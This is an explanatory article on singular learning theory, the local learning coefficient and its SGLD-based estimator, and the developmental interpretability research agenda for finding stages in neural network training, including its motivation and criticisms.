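# From Singular Learning Theory to Developmental Interpretability: Estimating Degeneracy and Finding Stages in Neural Network Training

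## Background: Bayesian learning when many parameters give the same model

Singular learning theory (SLT) describes mathematically how Bayesian learning behaves when many parameter settings produce the same model. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in general, starting in the late 1990s. Since 2023, a group of researchers has applied it to neural networks in a program called developmental interpretability. They save copies of a network throughout its training, estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at each copy, and use the resulting curve to find and explain stages in what the network learns. The LLC, one of Watanabe's quantities, describes how much room there is to change the parameters near a given setting without making the model worse.

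### Some machine learning terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network fits the data. Here it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The average is taken either over the n training examples (the training loss, Lₙ) or over the whole distribution they come from (the population loss, L). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

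Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier parts of an input to predict later parts better, without any change to the weights. An induction head is an attention head that contributes to this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it. In-context learning and induction heads both tend to appear over a short stretch of training, which makes them natural test cases for a theory of stages.

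### Learning as a distribution over weights

SGD ends with one weight vector. Bayesian learning ends with a probability distribution over all of them. It starts from a prior φ(w), which the modeler picks before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each w gives to the data. Up to normalization, the result is the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w))

The distribution sharpens as n grows because n appears in the exponent. If one weight vector has a training loss 0.01 lower than another, the ratio of its posterior density to the other's is about 22,000 times its prior value after 1,000 examples, and nearly 500 million times after 2,000. But if two weight vectors give identical predictions, the ratio stays at its prior value no matter how much data arrives.

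In the textbook case, a single weight vector is best, the posterior approaches a bell curve around it, and the width of the curve shrinks like 1/√n. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes learning in this case as a gradual gain in confidence. Much of classical statistics depends on this description, which fails for neural networks.

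### Regular and singular models

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if it meets two requirements. First, the model must be identifiable, meaning that different weights always give different probability distributions. Second, its Fisher information matrix must be positive definite everywhere in weight space. The matrix entry for weights i and j is the average, over the data, of the product of the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. For any direction in weight space, the matrix gives the mean squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the weights move that way, and it is positive definite if this rate is above zero in every direction.

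Models that are not regular are called singular. Watanabe's examples include neural networks, mixtures of bell curves, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. In general, a model with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular, so models built to extract hidden structure nearly always are.

Suppose a network uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. If we multiply all the weights going into a hidden unit, and its bias, by some positive number, and divide the weights going out of it by the same number, the network still computes the same function. So nearly every weight vector lies on a curve of weight vectors that no data could tell apart. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this symmetry to prove that the Fisher information matrix of a ReLU network is not positive definite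 at any weight vector with at least one nonzero weight or bias at a hidden unit. At weights that reproduce the true distribution, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is degenerate too. So one should never approximate the posterior there by a bell curve, because the approximation divides by the determinant of the Hessian, which is zero.

Rescaling explains only part of the degeneracy. Murfet and colleagues took a small network with 21 weights and a true distribution for which the best weights form a smooth five-dimensional surface. If the loss rose quadratically in the 16 remaining directions, the learning coefficient would be 8. Their sampling estimate was less than a tenth of that. The loss around those weights is much flatter than quadratic, which counting symmetries would not have revealed.

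### The local learning coefficient as a volume exponent

To measure this kind of flatness, take a weight vector w₀ where the population loss has a local minimum, and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, so does the volume, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through the speed at which it does so:

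V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, the whole number m is the local multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so each halving adds λ bits to the information needed to specify the low-loss region. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the point is highly degenerate.

With two weights one can do the calculation by hand. Keep both between −1 and 1, and put the minimum at the origin.

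For the loss w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the region keeps the same shape as ε changes, and its width is proportional to ε^(1/4). Its area is proportional to the square of its width, and therefore to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. To find the area of the region in the square [−1, 1]² where the loss is at most ε, we fix w₂ and measure the range of allowed w₁. This range is |w₁| ≤ √ε/w₂² when |w₂| > ε^(1/4), and the full width of the square otherwise. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ is its exponent, 1/4.

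The last case, w₁²w₂², is, up to a constant factor, the loss of about the smallest possible deep network. The network has one input x, two layers with a single weight each, and output w₂w₁x, and its target is always zero. The slices now have half-width √ε/|w₂|, and summing 1/|w₂| produces a logarithm. The area is 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity m = 2.

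| Loss | LLC (λ) | Multiplicity (m) | Share of the square with loss under 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% |

Two rules in Watanabe's 2024 review account for all four values. A single weight with loss w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k), so w² contributes 1/2 and w⁴ contributes 1/4. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the contributions add. When it is a product, the LLC equals the smallest contribution, and a tie for smallest raises the multiplicity. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. For sums, the LLC therefore counts directions, with flatter directions counting for less. In a regular model with d weights, every direction is quadratic, so λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it.

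The learning coefficient λ does not depend on how steep the basin is. If the first loss is changed to 100w₁² + 100w₂², the disc becomes a hundred times smaller, but its area is still proportional to ε, so only the constant c changes and λ is still 1. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Conversely, losses with the same Hessian can have different LLCs. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, but their coefficients differ by a factor of two. Steepness and degeneracy separate cleanly only in the limit as ε goes to zero. At any fixed tolerance the steep basin holds less volume than the shallow one, and measurements on actual networks are always made at a fixed tolerance.

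Because λ is defined in the limit, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues show that a smooth, invertible change of variables can alter c but not λ, because it stretches volumes by factors that stay between two positive bounds. Several Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, and rescaling a ReLU network can change their values without changing what the network computes.

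A low LLC indicates that a solution is simple only relative to the model, and the function it computes can still be complex. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The model computes the simple function at w = 1, where the LLC, λ, is 1/2, and the lookup table at w = 0, where λ is 1/16. They offered this example partly in response to Skalse's objection that a bias toward low-LLC solutions cannot by itself explain why networks favor simple functions. They agree with the objection, but suspect that the LLC and the complexity of the function correspond more closely in realistic networks than in their example.

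### Local and global coefficients

Watanabe originally defined the coefficient over the whole parameter space rather than a small ball. This global coefficient equals the smallest local coefficient among the best weights. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy loss, (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the entire vertical line w₁ = 1 and at one isolated point, the origin. The loss rises quadratically on either side of the line, so the LLC there is 1/2. Around the origin it rises as the eighth power of the distance, so the LLC there is 1/4. The global coefficient is therefore 1/4, and at small tolerances most of the low-loss volume is near the origin, even though the line contains infinitely many perfect solutions.

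The global learning coefficient matters for choosing between statistical models. But a training run passes through particular points in weight space and stops at one of them, so developmental interpretability needs the local learning coefficient.

### The free energy formula

The LLC matters to learning because it controls how much posterior weight a region receives. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of that weight before normalization:

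F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

with the integral running over the region. The lower the free energy, the more of the posterior the region holds. Watanabe's central theorem gives its value for large n:

F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

where L now stands for the training loss at the best point of the region. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. A point whose loss exceeds the minimum by K enters the integral with a factor exp(−nK), which is close to 1 while K is well below 1/n and close to 0 once K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take the negative logarithm, and the formula drops out. More data amounts to a smaller tolerance.

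The first term penalizes misfit and grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with log n. At a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so raising λ by 1 adds as much to the free energy as raising the loss by 0.0000138 per example. The region with the lowest free energy can therefore change as data accumulate. The third term is a small correction that vanishes when m is 1. The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows and includes the effects of the prior and the constant c, including curvature.

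The theorem requires the weights to lie in a bounded region, the prior to be positive at the points in question, and the examples to be independent draws from one distribution. The local version also requires w₀ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. Two further conditions are harder to take for granted.

One condition is that the log-probabilities are analytic in the weights, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. ReLU can break this condition because it has a corner at zero, and Murfet and colleagues give an example of a model with a single bias where the third derivative of the loss jumps. They think this is probably harmless, because their estimates for small ReLU networks were close to those for the same networks with a smooth approximation of ReLU.

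The other condition is relatively finite variance. It concerns the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the best model and a nearby w assign to each example. The average of this log-ratio must be at least some fixed fraction of the average of its square. This means that a w that is almost as good as the best on average must also be almost as good on individual examples, rather than having large gains and losses that cancel. All the best weights must also give the same predictions. Both requirements hold automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, as when researchers generate the training data with a network of the same kind. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. No setting of a transformer's weights is likely to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly, so applying the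 theorem to language models relies on an assumption that may not hold.

Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, from algebraic geometry, makes a proof possible. The set of best weights can cross itself and form cusps, and near such points both the volume and the random fluctuations of the training loss are hard to handle. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss is, in each patch, a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯, like the product examples above. The change of coordinates also introduces a stretching factor that behaves like another product of powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) ⋯. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches. Watanabe works through a small neural network with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In the patch that gives the smallest value, the loss becomes a²b⁴ times a positive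 factor, with stretching |a|b². The coordinate a gives 2/2 and b gives 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half of what a regular model with three weights would have. As Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the new coordinates also make the fluctuations manageable, whereas in the original coordinates they take the undefined form 0/0 at the best weights.

### Origins and first uses

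Watanabe had first proved the formula by 1999. Watanabe (2001), *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, gave the full treatment for the average free energy when the model can reproduce the truth. The book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) extended the result from the average to the free energy as a random quantity. A 2010 paper covered cases in which the model cannot reproduce the truth, and a second book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), restated the theory for statisticians. In this literature, λ is usually called the real log canonical threshold, its name in algebraic geometry.

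The first practical use was model selection. Statisticians often choose between models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the free energy formula with d/2 in place of λ. This makes the penalty enormous for a network with millions of weights, so BIC would almost never favor one. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a mathematical error, because BIC relies on the bell-curve approximation. With the correct λ, the penalty may be far smaller. λ also determines the prediction error. When predictions are averaged over the posterior, the expected excess error is about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model.

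λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice. Watanabe's 2012 paper avoids this problem with the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which averages the total training loss over a flattened posterior where the loss has only 1/log n of its usual weight. The result agrees with the free energy up to the log n term, and computing it doesn't require knowing λ. The LLC estimator for neural networks is a local estimator derived from WBIC. A companion criterion, WAIC, estimates prediction error by adding to the training loss a penalty for how much the log-probability of each example varies across the posterior. Lau and colleagues cite applications of the learning coefficient and related quantities in ecology, neuroscience and the study of Covid-19 transmission.

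Exact values of λ are known for few families of models, and not for transformers. Resolving singularities is usually impractical, and mathematicians have done it one family at a time, for mixtures, Boltzmann machines, networks with a single hidden layer and, in 2024, deep linear networks of any depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that handles every polynomial in two parameters.

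Watanabe's 2024 review also connects the theory to aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions. When a model is identifiable, each parameter has a fixed role, so a person can inspect the fitted values to see why the model produces its outputs. Parameters in a singular model have no fixed roles, so inspecting the weights cannot establish whether the network has learned what its designer intended.

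## Turning the theory into claims about training

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior can jump from one region of weight space to another as data accumulate. Suppose region A contains a simple solution and region B a more complex but more accurate one. If we leave out the smaller terms, B holds more of the posterior than A when

n · (loss gap) > (LLC gap) · log n

The left side grows faster, so B leads once there is enough data. With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 5, the two sides are equal when n/log n = 500, which happens near n = 4,170. If A and B share the whole posterior between them, the handover looks like this:

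| Examples (n) | B's advantage in fit (0.01n) | B's extra complexity cost (5 log n) | B's share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 0.004% |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 0.3% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50% |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.9% |

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls such regions phases, the crossing point a critical sample size, and the jump a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model the LLC is d/2 everywhere, so the complexity terms cancel. With the same loss gap, B would then hold the larger share of the posterior almost from the start, and 95% by 300 examples.

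The formula also implies that, as n grows, each jump takes the posterior to a region with lower loss and a higher LLC than the previous one. If the new region had lower loss without a higher LLC, the posterior would already have favored it.

All of this applies a formula for large n at a particular, finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that theory alone can settle when the comparison is valid. The terms the formula omits can matter. If they favored A by a factor of 20, the crossing would move from 4,170 to about 4,500. Watanabe points out that even a huge dataset is far from infinite relative to a deep network.

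### From posteriors to training runs

A larger gap between the theorem and deep learning is that the theorem describes a distribution over all weights as the number of examples increases, while a training run is one path of weights over time. SGD only follows the local slope of the loss, so it may never reach the region that holds most of the posterior probability if that region is far away or behind a high barrier.

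Chen and colleagues use a separate term, dynamical transition, for when a training run spends some time near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) and later comes near another, without passing near a third in between. The usual sign is a plateau in the loss followed by a drop.

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out the field's research agenda in the July 2023 post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Their central conjecture is that most of the sudden changes that deep learning researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in SLT's sense. They concede that the status of phase transitions during training is unclear, because in physics a single particle has no phase transitions, and an SGD run resembles a single particle.

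The main argument for the conjecture is that the geometry of the loss causes both kinds of transition. Near a critical point the slope is almost zero, so SGD slows down and the loss levels off. The phases of the posterior also form around critical points. This is a good reason to expect the same critical points to matter in both processes, but it doesn't show that SGD passes them in the same order as the posterior.

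Chen and colleagues later stated a more careful version, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training makes a dynamical transition from A to B, the posterior also jumps from A to B at some sample size. The converse need not hold, since the posterior can make jumps that SGD never makes.

Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed applying SLT to alignment, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that nobody had rigorously justified the step from samples to training time. He treated it as a prediction to test. The best precedent came from deep linear networks (stacked matrices with no nonlinearities). When their initial weights are small, these networks tend to learn a low-rank approximation to the target first and then add one rank at a time, so complexity rises as loss falls. Murfet called it a big leap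 to assume the same of neural networks in general.

### Why organize the field around transitions?

Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons for studying transitions besides the conjecture. Other researchers had already reported sudden changes during training, including when induction heads form and when the game-playing system AlphaZero learns chess concepts. Transitions should also be easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition and large-scale order appears. And they might be universal, recurring across networks much as every mouse has the same organs.

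The last two reasons come from the physics of second-order transitions, in which a system changes continuously but some of its responses diverge. The jump from A to B is a first-order transition, in which one minimum of the free energy drops below another. For a first-order transition, one would look for a jump in a quantity such as the LLC, and the physics of universality doesn't apply directly.

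### From an open problem to an organization

The 2020 paper by Murfet and colleagues ended with a list of open problems, including how SGD relates to the posterior and how to estimate the learning coefficient of a large network, for which no procedure existed. The list did not include alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment, and Murfet initially answered that it could contribute nothing. Murfet told AXRP that reading more about alignment and seeing the pace of AI progress prompted a second look. This led to the idea that phase transitions might help explain how structure forms in a network, as stages of development do for an embryo.

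In June 2023 a two-week summit, held online and in Berkeley, brought the two communities together. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, expected that understanding how an AI system constructs its knowledge would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress would probably require breakthroughs in that understanding. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of explanatory posts from the same month, was also cautious, calling the application to alignment "still speculative".

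The agenda followed on July 12. In October, three of its four authors launched Timaeus, a research organization with an initial grant of $142,000, while Murfet remained at the University of Melbourne. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) described the organization as "dedicated to making fundamental breakthroughs in technical AI alignment".

### The two-phase plan

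Hoogland and colleagues allotted six months to sanity checks, in which they would assemble a library of known transitions and test whether existing tools could detect them. They would start with the toy model of superposition, a small network that has to represent more features than it has hidden dimensions. They would then move on to induction heads, and after that to a range of networks, from vision to code, in which other researchers had already found particular circuits (groups of weights that carry out an identifiable computation).

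For each of these networks, they planned to:

- locate transitions using the loss, the learning coefficient and related quantities, and save checkpoints there
- sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones
- examine the checkpoints with the methods of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations
- compare the resulting history with the circuits in the finished network.

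The second phase would develop finer ways to measure the structure that forms in a transition. The authors did not yet know how to do this.

Researchers studied toy models first because a null result in a large network would be ambiguous. If the estimated LLC curve showed no jump, there might have been no transition, or the estimator might have failed to detect it. In a small enough model, researchers can calculate the critical points and show the posterior's jumps directly, so they know what the estimator should detect.

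### What it was supposed to do for alignment

At a minimum, Hoogland and colleagues hoped to detect when a network's structure changes and which weights are involved. Evaluators would then know when and where to look, so safety checks would take less work. Ideally, developers would see a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness forming, and then intervene or stop the run. The most ambitious hope was to read the sequence of transitions as a partial record of the program that the network ends up running. They compared this to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic under which a program can double as a transcript of its own construction.

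John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment that the post understated its case. In his view, a network changes slowly between transitions, so an observer can extrapolate and has plenty of warning. Extrapolation fails at the transitions, so they matter most for safety.

Stopping a run in time requires early warning, though. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether the method could reveal an algorithm before the network transitions to it. Murfet replied that training and test loss lag behind a transition, and that in the toy model the learning coefficient seemed to register one earlier, but didn't know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. Murfet guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is available at the transition itself, which would be enough for interpreting the network but not for preventing the structure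 from forming.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, rated the agenda among the most interesting in the field but doubted that it should center on transitions. SLT might explain why networks generalize beyond their training data whether or not they learn in jumps, and Kosoy considered that more important than explaining the transitions. Kosoy also thought the theory still needed to account for SGD rather than ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, and to explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

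### Four ways to fail

The agenda includes a list of ways in which it could turn out to be wrong.

Transitions could be too rare to explain much of what a network learns. Induction heads might form in one while the network learns almost everything else gradually. The smooth loss curves of large language models seem to support this, but Murfet argued on AXRP that they are unreliable evidence because a large network learns many things at once. While learning of one structure has plateaued, the network may still be memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. On this view, most transitions involve only some of the weights and some of the data, and a single LLC for the whole network could miss them too.

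Transitions could instead be too frequent, occurring almost constantly somewhere in the network, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter. Studying them would then not make the network any easier to understand.

The transitions could be so large that each one involves most of the network, and researchers would then have to reinterpret the whole network every time. The post offers counterevidence only for this possibility. Networks can reach excellent performance even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace of the weights, and pruning can remove many weights with little loss in performance. Both findings suggest that learning is fairly local, though neither is directly about transitions.

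Finally, the transitions could be too isolated to combine into an account of the finished network, even if researchers understood each one.

A later discussion of the Timaeus announcement raised the further possibility that the large transitions are visible without SLT, while those relevant to alignment are so small that finding them takes a great deal of computation. In that case, researchers would have no transitions of intermediate size on which to develop the methods.

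None of this had a set threshold. The working hypothesis was that "enough" of a network's structure emerges in transitions to make them a useful organizing principle, but how much would be enough was left unspecified. The six months of checks could therefore make the hypothesis more or less plausible, but no result would have refuted it.

### What counts as a phase transition?

Timaeus's announcement called phase transitions in neural network training an established fact, but said it was not yet clear how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. A commenter questioned whether anyone had shown that they occur in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves have a plateau, a steep drop and another plateau. But in physics a phase transition involves a change in the minima of some energy, and the commenter knew of no clear case of that in a realistic network.

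S-curves can have a simpler explanation. Suppose a skill depends on two weights whose product should equal 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights start at 0.001, both gradients are small at first, so the product hardly changes for a long time. It then rises quickly and levels off near 1. With squared error and very small steps, it follows a logistic curve exactly. The commenter suspected that induction heads, which need several components to work together, produce their S-curves this way.

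A co-author of the toy model paper replied by distinguishing dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones. An S-curve like the one above is a dynamical transition, because the run starts near one critical point (both weights at zero) and ends at another. Whether there is also an underlying Bayesian transition is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by estimating the LLC at both critical points. For large n, the only real requirement is that the LLC be higher at the later point than at the earlier one.

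This makes the antecedent hypothesis testable in networks whose phases nobody can calculate, but the test is fairly weak. Learning something new may well constrain the weights more, and so raise the LLC, whatever the mechanism. The implied jump can also fall at a sample size too small for the formula to be reliable. For example, if the loss drops by 1 and the LLC rises by 10, the jump comes at about 36 examples.

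The co-author agreed that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. The commenter asked researchers to specify which notion of phase transition they mean, especially when citing other people's work. This request applies to the agenda too, because its examples from the literature are all changes over training time, and the agenda was meant to test whether those changes are phase transitions in SLT's sense.

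## Building an estimator that runs on a neural network

To compare the LLC at two checkpoints, researchers have to estimate it in networks where they can't calculate it exactly. Applying the definition directly doesn't work in a large network. It would mean drawing random weights near a checkpoint, counting how many have a loss within ε of the minimum, and repeating this with smaller ε. If the LLC is 1,000, each halving of ε divides the low-loss volume by about 2^1000, so random draws would almost never land in it.

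Lau et al. (2025) work from the free energy instead. They start with a formula that holds for large n but is impossible to compute, and replace its difficult parts one at a time, losing something with each replacement, until each sample takes about as much compute as one step of SGD.

### From the free energy to an average loss

For a small ball around a checkpoint w*, the free energy F is roughly nLₙ(w*) + λ log n. Solving for λ gives

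λ ≈ (F − nLₙ(w*)) / log n

This ignores the log log n term and the bounded remainder. Both shrink relative to log n, but very slowly. At 100,000 examples, log n is 11.5, so a remainder of 5 shifts the result by 0.43, and halving that shift would take 10 billion examples.

F is still an integral over a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and keeping a sampler inside a hard boundary is difficult. The second step replaces the ball with a Gaussian prior centered on the checkpoint w*, which multiplies the posterior by exp(−½γ‖w − w*‖²). The localization strength γ sets how strongly this prior pulls the weights back toward w*. Along a direction where the loss is flat, the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.1 when γ is 100.

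The free energy theorem assumes a bounded region, but a Gaussian extends over the whole weight space. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy with the Gaussian term included grows like some coefficient times log n. They only conjecture that this coefficient is the LLC, and they leave open what conditions γ has to meet.

The third step uses Watanabe's WBIC to remove the integral. Suppose we multiply the loss in the posterior by an inverse temperature β and call the resulting free energy F(β). F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to 1, and F(1) is the free energy we want. The slope of F at β is the average of nLₙ(w) over the posterior at that β, so F(1) is the mean of these averages over β from 0 to 1. Computing it this way would require sampling at many temperatures.

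Watanabe proved that one temperature is enough to estimate F(1). The average of nLₙ(w) falls steadily as β rises, so it equals F(1) at exactly one β between 0 and 1, and for large n this β is close to 1/log n. This is roughly because the average exceeds nLₙ(w*) by about λ/β once β is well above 1/n. The integral of λ/β from 1/n to 1 is λ log n, which is also the value of λ/β at β = 1/log n.

Putting the average loss in place of F gives the estimator:

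λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

E is the average over the local posterior, whose density is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²). So λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss as the weights vary near the checkpoint. With 100,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is 8,686, so an estimate of 100 means the loss rises by only 0.0115 on average.

Watanabe's theorem also allows β to be any constant multiple of 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) relies on this because the sampler often behaves better at other temperatures.

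### Errors that remain with a perfect sampler

Using a single temperature introduces a random error that depends on the training data. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, the standard deviation of this error in λ̂ is at most about √(λ/(2 log n)) for large n. With λ = 100 and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 2. The error term vanishes in some models, including all regular ones.

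WBIC also has a bias, which Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traced to the singular fluctuation, a measure of how much the log-probabilities of individual examples vary across the posterior. In Imai's test on 42 measurements of the strength of pine wood, the exact log marginal likelihood (the negative of the free energy) was −310.13 for one model, while WBIC gave −308.09. Subtracting an estimate of the singular fluctuation brought the WBIC value to −310.10.

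The bias of λ̂ is the singular fluctuation times β. For learning the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, λ and the singular fluctuation are both 1/2, so the estimate averages about 0.457 at 100,000 examples.

The baseline Lₙ(w*) causes an error in the other direction. In the theory, w* is a local minimum of the population loss, but researchers only have the weights that training found. Those weights fit the training data a little too well, which lowers the baseline and raises the estimate. For the bell curve, the two errors cancel on average. Watanabe warns that the baseline error can be much larger in singular models than in regular ones. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same data to find the weights and to compute the estimate, but they saw no harm from this in deep linear networks.

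One of Watanabe's corollaries gives an estimator that doesn't need the baseline. It subtracts the average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β₂ from the average at β₁, then divides by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. This also converges to λ but requires a second round of sampling.

### Why the formula returns the exponent

The formula is easy to check on a loss of w^(2k) with a single weight, where the LLC is 1/(2k). Leave out the pull and the randomness of the data, so that the density is proportional to exp(−nβw^(2k)). Integration by parts gives

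∫ exp(−nβw^(2k)) dw = 2k ∫ nβw^(2k) exp(−nβw^(2k)) dw

Dividing both sides by the integral on the left gives 1 = 2k · nβE[w^(2k)]. The loss at the checkpoint is zero, so λ̂ = nβE[w^(2k)] = 1/(2k). This is exact for every n and β.

The same holds for more complicated shapes. If the volume with excess loss below ε is cε^λ, the density of excess losses is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβε). The excess loss then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Watanabe's proof takes this step after resolving the singularities.

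### Sampling with SGLD

The average over the local posterior has no closed form in a neural network, so Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the sampler changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here η is the step size, ∇Lₘ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of m examples, and the noise is an independent Gaussian draw with variance η for each weight. The gradient pushes the weights toward lower loss, the second term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. With gradients computed on the full dataset and infinitely small steps, the distribution of the weights would converge to the local posterior.

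SGLD's finite step size introduces error. Exact samplers correct for this by rejecting some steps, which requires the loss on the whole dataset, but SGLD accepts them all. For the loss ½aw² with full gradients, the error can be calculated exactly. The long-run variance of the weight is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηH/4), where H = nβa + γ and η is the step size, and the sampler diverges once ηH exceeds 4. With nβ = 8,686, γ = 100 and η = 0.00001, the variance is 2% too high in a direction with a = 1, and the sampler diverges in any direction with a above 46. Smaller steps prevent divergence but slow down exploration of shallow directions. Even at this step size, the sampler needs about 1,000 steps for most of the starting point's influence to fade when a = 0.01.

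This is why newer work, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), uses a preconditioned form of SGLD, which adapts each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients.

Replacing full gradients with batch gradients adds some noise and, as Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. In a small ReLU network, their SGLD estimates nevertheless agreed with those from an exact sampler.

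Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply to deep linear networks with two or more layers. The proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, and these networks exceed it because the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N. Earlier work shows that Langevin sampling with full gradients diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

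On the loss w⁴, a sampler could diverge in theory and still be useful. With the settings above, once |w| exceeds about 3.4, each gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands even farther from it on the other side. But a sampler that starts at zero stays within a few tenths of zero, so a run of realistic length would almost certainly never reach 3.4. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling in general as an open problem, and think the central question is which region the sampler effectively explores.

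### Reusing the batch losses

Evaluating Lₙ on the full dataset at every sampled point would undo most of the savings in computation. Computing the gradient already produces the loss on the current batch, so Lau and colleagues average these batch losses instead.

Multiplying by nβ magnifies the noise in the batch losses. Suppose the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, and each batch contains 500 examples drawn at random. A single batch loss then has a standard error of 0.045, which becomes 388 after multiplication by nβ = 8,686. Averaging over 1,000 steps reduces the error to about 12, which is still large if the LLC is small.

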